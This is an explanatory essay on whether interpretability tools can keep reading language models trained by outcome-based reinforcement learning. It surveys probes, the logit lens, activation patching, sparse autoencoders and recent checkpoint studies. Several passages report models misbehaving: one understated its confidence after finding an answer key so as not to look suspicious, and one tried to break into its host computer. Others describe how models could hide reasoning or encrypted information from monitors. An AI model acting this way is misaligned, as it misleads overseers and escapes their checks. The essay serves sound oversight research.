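# Can interpretability tools keep pace with AI systems that reinforcement learning makes opaque?

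## How models are trained by reinforcement and how their activations are read

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and interpretability tools examine the numbers involved. Some of these are weights (also called parameters), which training adjusts and which stay fixed afterwards. The rest are activations, which the network computes anew for each input. Researchers with access to a model can record all of them, but Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* notes that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation."

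Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Researchers disagree about whether tools that read activations will keep working on models trained this way. The disagreement depends on what the training rewards and on the assumptions behind each tool.

### Learning from text and learning from results

A language model starts with random weights. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this process repeats trillions of times. The model actually predicts tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 uses four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The existing text provides the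 correct answer for every token.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for the result it reaches, whatever steps it takes to get there. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked solutions, and set it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one. For programming contests, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The only other reward was for format, chiefly for placing the reasoning between designated markers. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% correct on problems from a US mathematics competition. In August 2026, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* described this kind of training as a standard component of language-model development.

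The basic rule for turning rewards into new weights, the policy gradient, fits on one line:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(action)

Here π(action) is the probability the model gave to the action it took, which for a language model is the token it wrote. ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise the logarithm of this probability fastest. A, the advantage, measures how much better the result was than expected. The rule therefore makes actions more likely after a good result and less likely after a poor one, as OpenAI's tutorial *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains.

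DeepSeek estimated the expected reward by having the model answer each question 16 times and averaging the rewards. An answer's advantage was its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a decisive step, a pointless detour and a slip that the model later corrected all get the same push. Over many samples, the pushes on tokens that make no difference tend to cancel out, so training favors whatever raises the score, whether or not a person could follow it.

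So the rule constrains neither the wording of the intermediate steps nor the activations behind them. DeepSeek left the steps free, hypothesizing that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. It also had a practical reason. Developers can train a second model to grade each step, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the first model may then learn to write steps that look correct to the grader but are not.

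Given this freedom, R1-Zero produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning started from pretrained weights, and DeepSeek's full formula includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The penalty was light (coefficient 0.001), and the researchers replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) observes that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like ordinary supervised learning, except that the model generates the outputs it is trained on.

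### One word's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes each token through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has 48 layers. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and follow its last word. The model first converts "in" into a vector, which in this version of GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers. Each layer then makes two additions to the vector. A component called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and this is how anything about the Eiffel Tower can reach the position of "in". A second component, the multilayer perceptron, transforms what is already at that position. In symbols, with h for the vector:

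h after the layer = h before the layer + attention's output + perceptron's output

The vector after any layer is thus the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Most of the tools described below read the residual stream at one chosen layer and position.

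After the last layer, the output layer converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 of them for GPT-2) and the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to select a token, perhaps "Paris", appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

A model generates its chain of thought, the text it writes for itself while working on a problem, in the same loop. Every token goes back in as input, so the model can use results it wrote down earlier. DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and later twice as many. People can read this text without special tools, as long as it stays legible. But the text doesn't show the dozens of layers of arithmetic that produce each token. Some experimental models pass vectors from step to step instead of words, which is called latent reasoning.

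### Linear probes

A single number in the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of the numbers, and hope that a concept such as "this text is hostile" corresponds to one of them. Barez and colleagues consider this linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others.

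The most direct way to look for such a direction is with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations with labels that people have supplied or approved. Training produces one weight for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold.

As a made-up example, suppose each comment produces an activation of just two numbers, and four comments with known labels serve as training data. Suppose training produces the weights (2, −1) and a threshold of 1. A comment's score is then twice the first number minus the second, and any score above 1 means "toxic".

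| Comment | Activation | Score | Probe's verdict | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | (3, 1) | 5 | toxic | toxic |
| Training 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | toxic | toxic |
| Training 3 | (1, 3) | −1 | harmless | harmless |
| Training 4 | (0, 1) | −1 | harmless | harmless |
| New A: an insult | (2, 1) | 3 | toxic | toxic |
| New B: quotes an insult to object to it | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 | toxic | harmless |

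The probe gets every training example right but fails on comment B. Perhaps the first number tracks insulting words rather than hostile intent. The two occurred together in the training data, so the probe could not learn to distinguish them from that data.

Real probes work the same way with more numbers. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a probe for toxic comments that used 2,000 labelled examples and GPT-2's activations at the last token. Given a random toxic comment and a random harmless one, it scored the toxic one higher 82% to 85% of the time, depending on the layer. Each training run took about four minutes on a laptop. Google has put probes into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. But Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*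 (2026) that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A probe depends on new inputs resembling the training data, as well as on the concept lying along a direction and somebody having thought to label it.

A working probe shows that a tool can extract information from a model's activations, but not that the model's behaviour depends on that information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* when they describe probes as detecting correlations rather than causes.

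### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels or training. It takes an activation from the middle of the model, passes it directly through the output layer, and ranks the vocabulary by how likely each token would be if the model stopped at that point. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in a blog post, *interpreting GPT*. In GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and the later ones converged on the final answer. After the text "GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" in earlier layers and then "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive".

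The method assumes that middle layers store a concept along the same direction as the last layer, which isn't guaranteed. The original post noted that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation as GPT-2, but the method would then give a meaningless reading. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the method fails entirely on the BLOOM and OPT models. To address this problem, researchers using the tuned lens train a small correction for each layer so that the layer's reading matches the model's final output.

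Even where the logit lens works, it can miss information. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, but the lens ranked the word low until the last layers. The information must have been somewhere in the activations, in a form the lens could not show. Newer tools use a language model trained to describe an activation in whole sentences, so they are not limited to single tokens.

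### Activation patching and steering

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change the model's activations and check how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which is to save activations from one run, write them over the corresponding activations in another, and observe the effect. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and copied it into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model then predicted "Paris" instead of its usual "Rome".

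The logit lens had ranked "France" first at that spot and "Paris" third, so the top reading alone would have been a poor guide to what the activation could do. Patching gives firmer evidence because it tests cause and effect. It takes two inputs and measures the change in the output. It needs no labelled dataset, but a person must already have a hypothesis to choose two prompts that differ in the right respect. It also assumes that the rest of the network carries on as before. Quanta Magazine describes cases where this is false because other parts of a model took over the function of a part that researchers had switched off.

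Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to find the direction, which is to take the average activation over examples that show the behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. In the toy case above, the toxic training comments average (2.5, 1.5) and the harmless ones (0.5, 2), so the steering direction is (2, −0.5). Subtracting it from comment A's activation gives (0, 1.5), which the probe scores at −1.5, well below the threshold. Whether a real model would then write politer text depends on what its later layers do with the altered vector. Steering assumes that moving activations along a single direction increases or decreases a concept. This method also needs labelled examples, as a probe does.

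### Sparse autoencoders

Concepts that nobody has labelled are hard to find because single neurons, the network's smallest units, often respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

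The hypothesis led to the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a large number of unlabelled activations from one place in the model. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, with many more entries than the activation has numbers, and expresses each activation as a sum of a few features. Training balances reproducing the activation accurately against using as few features as possible.

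For two-number activations, the dictionary might hold three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.7, −0.7). The activation (−1.4, −1.4) is exactly twice the third feature, so the autoencoder gives the strengths 0, 0 and 2. Someone still has to work out what the third feature stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. This means that human judgement comes after training, rather than before it as with a probe. At Anthropic, another AI model does much of the work of naming features.

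In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet, and suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They had steered the model with a direction that no one had specified in advance.

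Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumptions that activations are sums of a few directions and that the description using the fewest directions matches the components the model uses. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features even without it. Their practical record is also disputed. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that they do not consistently beat simple linear methods on the tasks that probes perform.

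## The concern and the reply, stated as arguments

Probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders all rest on assumptions about how a network stores information. The concern is that reinforcement learning will break those assumptions and leave models opaque. But people use "opaque" in at least four senses, and a tool that fails on a model that is opaque in one sense may work well on one that is opaque in another.

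### Four senses of "opaque"

Sometimes a model's chain of thought drifts from ordinary language. Suppose a model writes "marinade" wherever a person would write "carry the one". A reader wouldn't understand the word, even though it stands for ordinary arithmetic and involves no deception. A probe trained on sums with and without carrying might well detect the step at that word.

Other computation never becomes text. A model asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower can answer "the euro" without writing "France". *The Story So Far*, a September 2026 overview of interpretability on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Anthropic's researchers found "France" in Claude's activations anyway. The omitted step uses a familiar concept, and nobody tried to hide it. Every transformer works partly like this because, as *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold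 taboos* points out, what passes between its layers is not natural language. Even a clear chain of thought may not match the computation behind it. In an interview published by O'Reilly, an interpretability researcher described models that write out a hard calculation while their internals show that they are guessing the answer.

People may also lack a word for what the system represents. A network that predicts which factory pumps will break down might rely on a single quantity, some blend of vibration, temperature and recent load, that engineers have never named. Even if the network printed the value of this quantity, the engineers wouldn't know what it meant.

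Finally, a system may conceal something that it could easily have said. *The Story So Far* recounts a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came across the answer key. The model gave the right answer but reported low confidence in it. A tool that translates activations into text described the model's reason, which was that high confidence would "look suspicious". Both the language and the idea were ordinary, but someone who saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt the stated confidence.

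### The concern

The argument that interpretability tools will fall behind has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers will devote more of training to rewarding results alone.
2. This moves a model's internal representations away from human ones.
3. Present tools depend on human-like representations.
4. The tools will therefore fail, perhaps without warning.

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organizations support the first premise. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that nearly all the training pressure on earlier language models came from text that people had written or judged. Outcome-based reinforcement learning lacks this link to people, so they write that it "might no longer incentivise legibility", especially if developers greatly increase the computing power they use for it. They also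 cite earlier experiments in which language models trained on outcomes drifted away from readable English.

However, they discuss the chain of thought, and the concern needs a claim about activations. Pretraining directly rewards human-like text but not human-like activations. If a model's activations resemble human concepts, that is presumably because those concepts help predict what people write. Korbak and colleagues note that reinforcement learning shapes the chain of thought much as it shapes activations, only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. Outcome-based training thus removes a direct pressure to be human-like that the activations never had. It doesn't follow that the activations will change as much as the text, or in the same way, and this would have to be measured.

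*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post based on work with Robert Geirhos, Oyvind Tafjord and Been Kim, supports the second premise. It predicts that explaining models through human concepts will work less and less often because the concepts models derive are so complex. But it lists reinforcement learning as only one cause, alongside trillions of tokens of pretraining data and quirks of architecture. If the post is right, models would grow less familiar even if developers stopped using outcome rewards.

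A stronger version of the concern appeared in September 2026, in the comments on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post about a new OpenAI model. One commenter imagined AI systems that keep learning while they work and quickly build on their own inventions. Such systems could develop new concepts and languages. The commenter argued that even a chain of thought written in standard tokens would then not help people translate, and that "activation vectors stop making sense."

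Another commenter replied that illegible text doesn't require continual learning, because researchers had already reported it in existing reasoning models. The commenter also cited a December 2025 paper, *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, which suggested that tools could still read the activations when the text was encoded. But the commenter added, "I don't think the experiment has been done for RL?"

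The doubt matters because a code that emerges through reward training need not correspond to English at all. When researchers instead teach a model to write English in code, the model already has the English concepts, and its activations may still represent them. Success at interpreting a taught code is therefore only weak evidence that tools can interpret an emergent one. The original claim was a prediction about future systems that learn continually, and the commenter offered no experiment to support it.

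The third premise, that present tools depend on human-like representations, holds to different degrees for different tools. A probe needs one labelled concept to lie along a direction, but the rest of the network's representations need not be human-like. A sparse autoencoder can isolate a feature that nobody understands. The logit lens is limited to single tokens, and tools that describe activations in sentences are limited to what sentences can express.

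The tools also differ in how visibly they fail. When the logit lens doesn't suit a layer, it often prints obvious nonsense. A probe gives a score for any activation, so its failures are harder to notice. Tools that write sentences can mislead more seriously, because their errors are fluent. *The Story So Far* warns that these tools tend to guess when they lack the information to answer. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* notes that a tool might report, for example, that a model was reasoning about being evaluated when the activation encodes no such reasoning.

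### The reply

The opposing argument has four premises:

- (a) Everything a system computes passes through activations, and researchers can record them.
- (b) Researchers fit their tools to these activations, and can refit them when the system changes.
- (c) Tools can decode enough of what matters for safety and put it into words.
- (d) Researchers can check the readings by intervening on the activations.

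The first of these is nearly trivial, because a developer can copy any number that the network computes. Consider all the activations at one layer of a transformer, at every position in the text. The next token depends on the input only through them:

input → activations at the layer → next token

Whatever influences the output must therefore be present in those numbers in some form. In practice, someone must record the activations at earlier positions too, because attention draws on them, along with any notes an agent may keep in files. Outsiders usually cannot see the activations of a company's private model. The other side has little to dispute here, but the premise establishes only that the information is present, not how hard it is to extract.

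Refitting also has some support. One participant in the Astra discussion expected natural language autoencoders to carry over to models that run the same layers repeatedly. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one of which turns an activation into text while the other rebuilds the activation from that text. Both start as copies of the model under study, so a new model can be used to build its own autoencoder. But *The Story So Far* points out that asking a copy of a model whether that model is plotting has obvious flaws.

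An older and broader case for optimism comes from neuroscience. Quintin Pope (2021), in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, asks readers to imagine researchers studying a collection of alien AI systems that they cannot copy, pause or rerun. The researchers have only 1960s technology and may insert at most ten electrodes into each system, each much larger than the circuits it is meant to measure. Neuroscientists have made progress on brains under similar conditions, though most people would predict little. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found that they could reward rats and change their behavior by passing a current through particular parts of the brain. Robert Heath showed similar results in humans ten years later.

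Evolution did not select brains for readability. Pope concludes that designs that are both capable and readable must be easy to find, and that engineers who aim for them should do better than evolution did. They could, for example, measure how well a tool can suppress a particular piece of a model's knowledge, then train models to score higher. Pope concedes that a model might learn to score well without becoming easier to understand.

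This argument is about what people could build if they tried. It is less reassuring about a system whose developers reward only results, although animals also learn partly from reward and researchers have still read something from their brains. One commenter on the essay objected that the reward regions match a human concept only coarsely, and that ignoring the mismatch would be disastrous when using such readings to oversee a superhuman AI. Pope answered that the example was a comparison, and that if such crude instruments got that far, brains must be much more readable than present networks, so networks have room to improve. Another commenter noted that a person in a brain scanner can tell a few truths and a few lies on request, which makes it easy to calibrate a lie detector. It was unclear whether anyone could get equally reliable examples from an AI.

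Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay by distinguishing two kinds of interpretability. "Ersatz interpretability" gathers clues, such as "it's a safe bet that the AI thinks there's a curve in the picture". "Real interpretability" would mean understanding what a trained model does, why and how, from top to bottom. Byrnes expected clues to remain useful even for superintelligent systems, and proposed training at least one classifier for every word in the dictionary. He thought full understanding was less likely, just as he doesn't expect ever to grasp some of the physicist Edward Witten's concepts about string theory beyond a vague sense of what they relate to. Pope replied that the two kinds lie on a spectrum, with better explanations covering more of the factors that determine a model's behaviour.

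Much of the concern is about full understanding, while the reply needs only the right clues. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* defends the field but accepts that understanding AI systems completely, down to the neuron, is neither likely nor desirable. Amodei is more ambitious and hopes for the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, but warns that AI as a whole is further ahead than interpretability and advancing very quickly.

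### Rotated, encrypted and nameless

Three thought experiments show how far recording an activation falls short of interpreting it. The first uses the made-up probe for toxic comments, with weights (2, −1) and a threshold of 1. Suppose further training rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and the later layers adjust so that the model behaves exactly as before.

| Comment | Old activation | New activation | Old probe's score on the new activation | Refitted probe's score | Correct label |
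|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | −5 | 5 | toxic |
| Training 2 | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | −6 | 2 | toxic |
| Training 3 | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) | −7 | −1 | harmless |
| Training 4 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 | harmless |

The old probe now classifies every comment as harmless, and its output shows no sign of a fault. But a new probe trained on the same four labelled comments can learn the weights (1, 2), which give exactly the original scores. Rotating the weights along with the activations leaves every score unchanged in any number of dimensions, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h for any rotation R, weights w and activation h.

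If reinforcement learning only rotated activations, the reply would easily hold, because developers could keep good labelled examples and refit the probe often enough. Keeping the probe accurate is harder when developers penalize a model for using the direction that the probe measures, while the concept still helps the model earn rewards. *The Story So Far* explains that the model may then store the concept in another direction or spread it over several.

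In the second experiment, the information is encrypted. Let b be 1 if a comment is toxic and 0 if it is harmless. One AI system flips a coin to get a secret bit k, shares k with a second system, and computes

c = b ⊕ k

where ⊕ means that c is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. A third system, the courier, receives only c and carries it to the second. Because k is equally likely to be 0 or 1, c is 1 half the time for toxic comments and half the time for harmless ones. Researchers could record every activation in the courier and train any probe they liked on them, and for b it would do no better than a coin toss.

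Here premise (a) is true but useless. The courier is a special case, though, because without k its behaviour cannot depend on b either. A system that acts on a secret needs some way to unlock it, and the decrypted version may well appear in its activations when it does. Even then, a tool may miss it. If c and k are both present, a linear probe fails because no weighted sum of two bits separates "equal" from "different", so recovering b takes a small nonlinear classifier. If a strong cipher replaces the single-bit key, finding the key or where the network decrypts the secret could be too hard in practice. Cryptographers also have methods for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it.

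Ordinary outcome-based training doesn't obviously favor such an elaborate scheme, but a milder form of hiding seems more plausible. A participant in the Astra discussion described how a model might hide one line of reasoning inside another. It would have to decode its earlier hidden message, take one hidden step and one innocuous step, and then choose a word that fits both. Another participant thought ordinary frontier models, with perhaps 50 to 100 layers, were already deep enough to do this.

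The third experiment concerns the nameless quantity in the pump network. The engineers can record it and may be able to isolate it with a sparse autoencoder. They can also raise it artificially and see the predicted failure date change. They may never need to know what it is if they only want to replace pumps in time. But they could hardly have trained a probe for it in advance, because nobody could have labelled the examples. They would also have little idea what to expect if the network began to use the quantity for a new purpose.

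People can sometimes learn a missing concept. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, the defender of the field points out that nobody knew the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies, until somebody devised it. Researchers may likewise find unfamiliar algorithms inside language models and learn them. Under the proposed test of success, which is demanding, they should be able to write an ordinary program that does the same job reasonably well, without training a neural network. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* proposes coining new words for what models represent. A word makes a concept easier to refer to, but if the concept is as hard as Witten's, most people who use the word still won't understand it.

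### Enough to matter, and how to check

The dispute is therefore about premises (c) and (d). Whether (c) is true depends largely on what counts as "enough of what matters", which varies with what the tool is used for. A company can detect requests for help with cyberattacks using a few reliable clues about a familiar subject, so a tool can be good enough for that job even if it falls far short of showing that a model has no hidden aims. Showing that would require a nearly complete inventory of the model's concepts, because a single concept in a form the tool can't read could undermine the result.

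Nobody has proved that humans will always be able to understand the important parts of a network's computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who define mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal explanations of how networks work, treat this as a conjecture. They call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that the field cannot succeed without it. Korbak and colleagues raised a more practical concern, that reliable interpretability tools for overseeing AI agents would still require research breakthroughs. This is partly why they wanted developers to preserve a readable chain of thought.

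The reply to the concern that tools may invent their readings is that researchers can test those readings by intervening on the model. In the Eiffel Tower example, Anthropic's researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, and the model then answered that the currency was the yuan. This is good evidence that the model was using what the tool had found.

An intervention can also show that a reading correctly identifies what a feature represents but mistakes how it affects the model's behavior. According to *The Story So Far*, Anthropic's researchers found features for security risks and unsafe code active while Claude Mythos Preview was trying to break into the computer it ran on. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, though one might have expected it to make the model safer. The features had apparently been helping the model recognize a risk and hold back.

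It is harder to show by intervention that a tool has found everything. When Anthropic suppressed the same model's representation of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, so the representation clearly mattered. But as *The Story So Far* observes, the researchers couldn't tell from this result whether they had removed 1% of the model's awareness of the test or all of it. If some of that awareness was stored in a form their tool couldn't read, the result would have looked the same.

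## What reinforcement learning changes inside a language model

The concern's second premise is that outcome-based reinforcement learning moves a model's internal representations away from human ones. Researchers can test this by saving copies of a language model (checkpoints) before, during and after that training, running the same text through each copy, and comparing the activations. In the small models they have compared, the activations changed little. The strangest text comes from much larger commercial models, whose activations outsiders cannot record, so the evidence from text and the evidence from activations rarely come from the same model.

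### How far the activations move

The simplest measure of how much training changes a model is the angle between its activations on the same prompt before and after training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether a probe trained on one model would work on models derived from it. Those trained by reinforcement learning had changed too little to be useful for this test. The cosine of the angle was at least 0.9998 for every prompt, or about one degree at most. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, had cosines between 0.79 and 0.96, or angles of roughly 16 to 38 degrees. Tsatsos also cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning updated only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters.

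Even a one-degree rotation gives an activation a component in a new direction, about 2% as long as the activation itself. The cosine doesn't show whether the model uses that component.

Researchers can also test what a probe can still extract from a model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's score for recalling information from its prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510. A probe refitted during training showed no trend, though the paper cautions that this doesn't prove the encoded information stayed constant. In a related model, probe accuracy rose most (from 0.787 to 0.953) during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. It then levelled off through the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

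### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

Neither measure shows which concepts changed. To find out, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*) trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from all the checkpoints, froze it, and used it to describe each checkpoint in turn. Separate autoencoders would have numbered their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one checkpoint's autoencoder would not have corresponded to feature 500 in the next.

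Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with 28 layers. They trained it on mathematics problems for 600 steps and rewarded it only if the answer was correct and inside the required markers. The dictionary had 12,288 features and used 32 of them to describe each activation at layer 27.

About ten features accounted for most of the substantial change. During training, the overlap between the features active in the original model and those active in the current checkpoint fell gradually from 100% to about 72%. The changes were concentrated near the output, where the largest shift in a feature's average strength was more than four times the largest at layer 6. Training strengthened features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step, and weakened features for connecting words and for the objects and units in a problem. All of these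 features are easy to understand.

Because the reward depended on format, Du and colleagues graded the answers with and without the format requirement. They also steered the original model with the strengthened features.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
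| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Most of the measured gain thus came from presenting answers in the rewarded form. When the researchers trained the model for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, its accuracy counting answers in any format reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% for the original model in that comparison, so its mathematics improved somewhat. The features explain this improvement less well. Switching off a small set related to arithmetic reduced the trained model's accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, but activating the same set in the original model recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 percentage points that reinforcement learning had added.

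The dictionary's fit hardly changed: it failed to reproduce 52.1% of the variance in the original model's activations and 53.9% in the final model's. This is limited evidence that interpretability tools remain useful after reinforcement learning. The dictionary's training data included activations from the reinforcement-trained checkpoints, so the experiment did not test an old tool on a new model. The dictionary also left more than half of the variance unexplained even in the original model.

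A fixed dictionary can miss a feature that training adds. Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the dictionary has two features, (1, 0, 0) for arithmetic operators and (0, 1, 0) for paragraph breaks. Training then adds a new concept along (0, 0, 1), and an activation changes from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 0.5). The dictionary gives the two features strengths of 3 and 1 in both cases. The only sign of the new concept is a squared error equal to 2.4% of the activation's squared length, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

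Suppose instead that the new concept lies along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and appears with strength 5, so the activation is (3, 4, 0). The dictionary reconstructs this activation with zero error, but the resulting description, three parts arithmetic operator and four parts paragraph break, is wrong.

Pooling the checkpoints means a new concept can get its own entry, but only if it is common enough to justify using one of the limited number available. Du and colleagues also took their main measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they could have missed a concept that the model used only halfway through a solution. They designed a synthetic test with known new features but report no results from it.

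Tsatsos describes earlier studies that applied a dictionary from a base model, one that has only been pretrained, to a later version. For Mistral-7B, the old dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting the next token, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat version. For Gemma v1 2B, the old dictionary reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly. These were ordinary chat models, so the results provide little evidence about models trained heavily on outcomes.

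### A base model and two trained copies

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Their method had four steps:

1. They trained two copies of a base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy received a reward for correct final answers. The other imitated complete solutions written by a larger model.
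2. They ran the same text through all three models and recorded the activations at the middle layer.
3. They trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads several models at once. It combines the three activations into one list of feature strengths, then rebuilds each model's activation from that list. Each feature has a separate direction for each model.
4. They compared the lengths of each feature's three directions. If a model makes no use of a feature, the feature's direction for that model shrinks towards zero.

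A feature's share for the reinforcement-trained copy is

share = length in that copy ÷ sum of the lengths in all three models

If the length is 1 in all three models, they all have the feature and the reinforcement-trained copy's share is one third. If the length is 0.1 in the base model, 0.1 in the fine-tuned copy and 1.8 in the reinforcement-trained copy, that last copy's share is 0.9 and the feature is almost exclusive to it.

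Shi and colleagues also trained crosscoders on the base model and one copy at a time. With two models, a share near 0 means training removed the feature, 0.5 means it kept the feature, and 1 means the feature is new. Most features lay near 0.5 for both copies, but the fine-tuned copy had a substantial number above 0.8 and a noticeable group near 0, while the reinforcement-trained copy had very few at either end. The researchers show these results as distributions and give no percentages for new, lost and kept features. They found the same pattern in two Qwen models and a Llama model, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

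Some of the contrast may come from the training settings, because the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was 50 times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. The crosscoder was also trained on general text and on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, so it may have missed features that appear only when the reinforcement-trained copy processes its own output. It covered the middle layer, whereas Du and colleagues found the most change near the output.

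One result casts doubt on whether a tool built for one checkpoint can be reused on later ones. The 50 features most specific to the reinforcement-trained copy changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training, while those of the fine-tuned copy were much more stable. However, the researchers trained a new crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable.

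To find features that cause the improvement, they selected questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained copy got right. They found 50 features in one model and 16 in another that were more active in the trained copy across five kinds of task. Switching these features off made the trained copy fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions, and forcing them on in the base model let it answer 12.5% to 56% correctly. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the effect, because the base model starts at zero and can only improve, while the trained copy starts at 100% and can only get worse. On the four-option science questions, the two base models reached 36% and 12.5% with the features forced on, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

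Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, studied a model trained with reinforcement learning to call external software tools. They reserved part of a crosscoder's dictionary for features exclusive to the trained model. Amplifying one of these features raised the rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. The most distinctive features responded to the template of a tool call, so formatting was again prominent. The researchers set the size of the reserved part in advance, at 3% to 10% of the dictionary, so that size doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning added. The crosscoder also altered the behaviour it was meant to describe. Replacing the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions was enough to raise the model's tool score from 19% to about 50%.

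### Why some chains of thought become illegible

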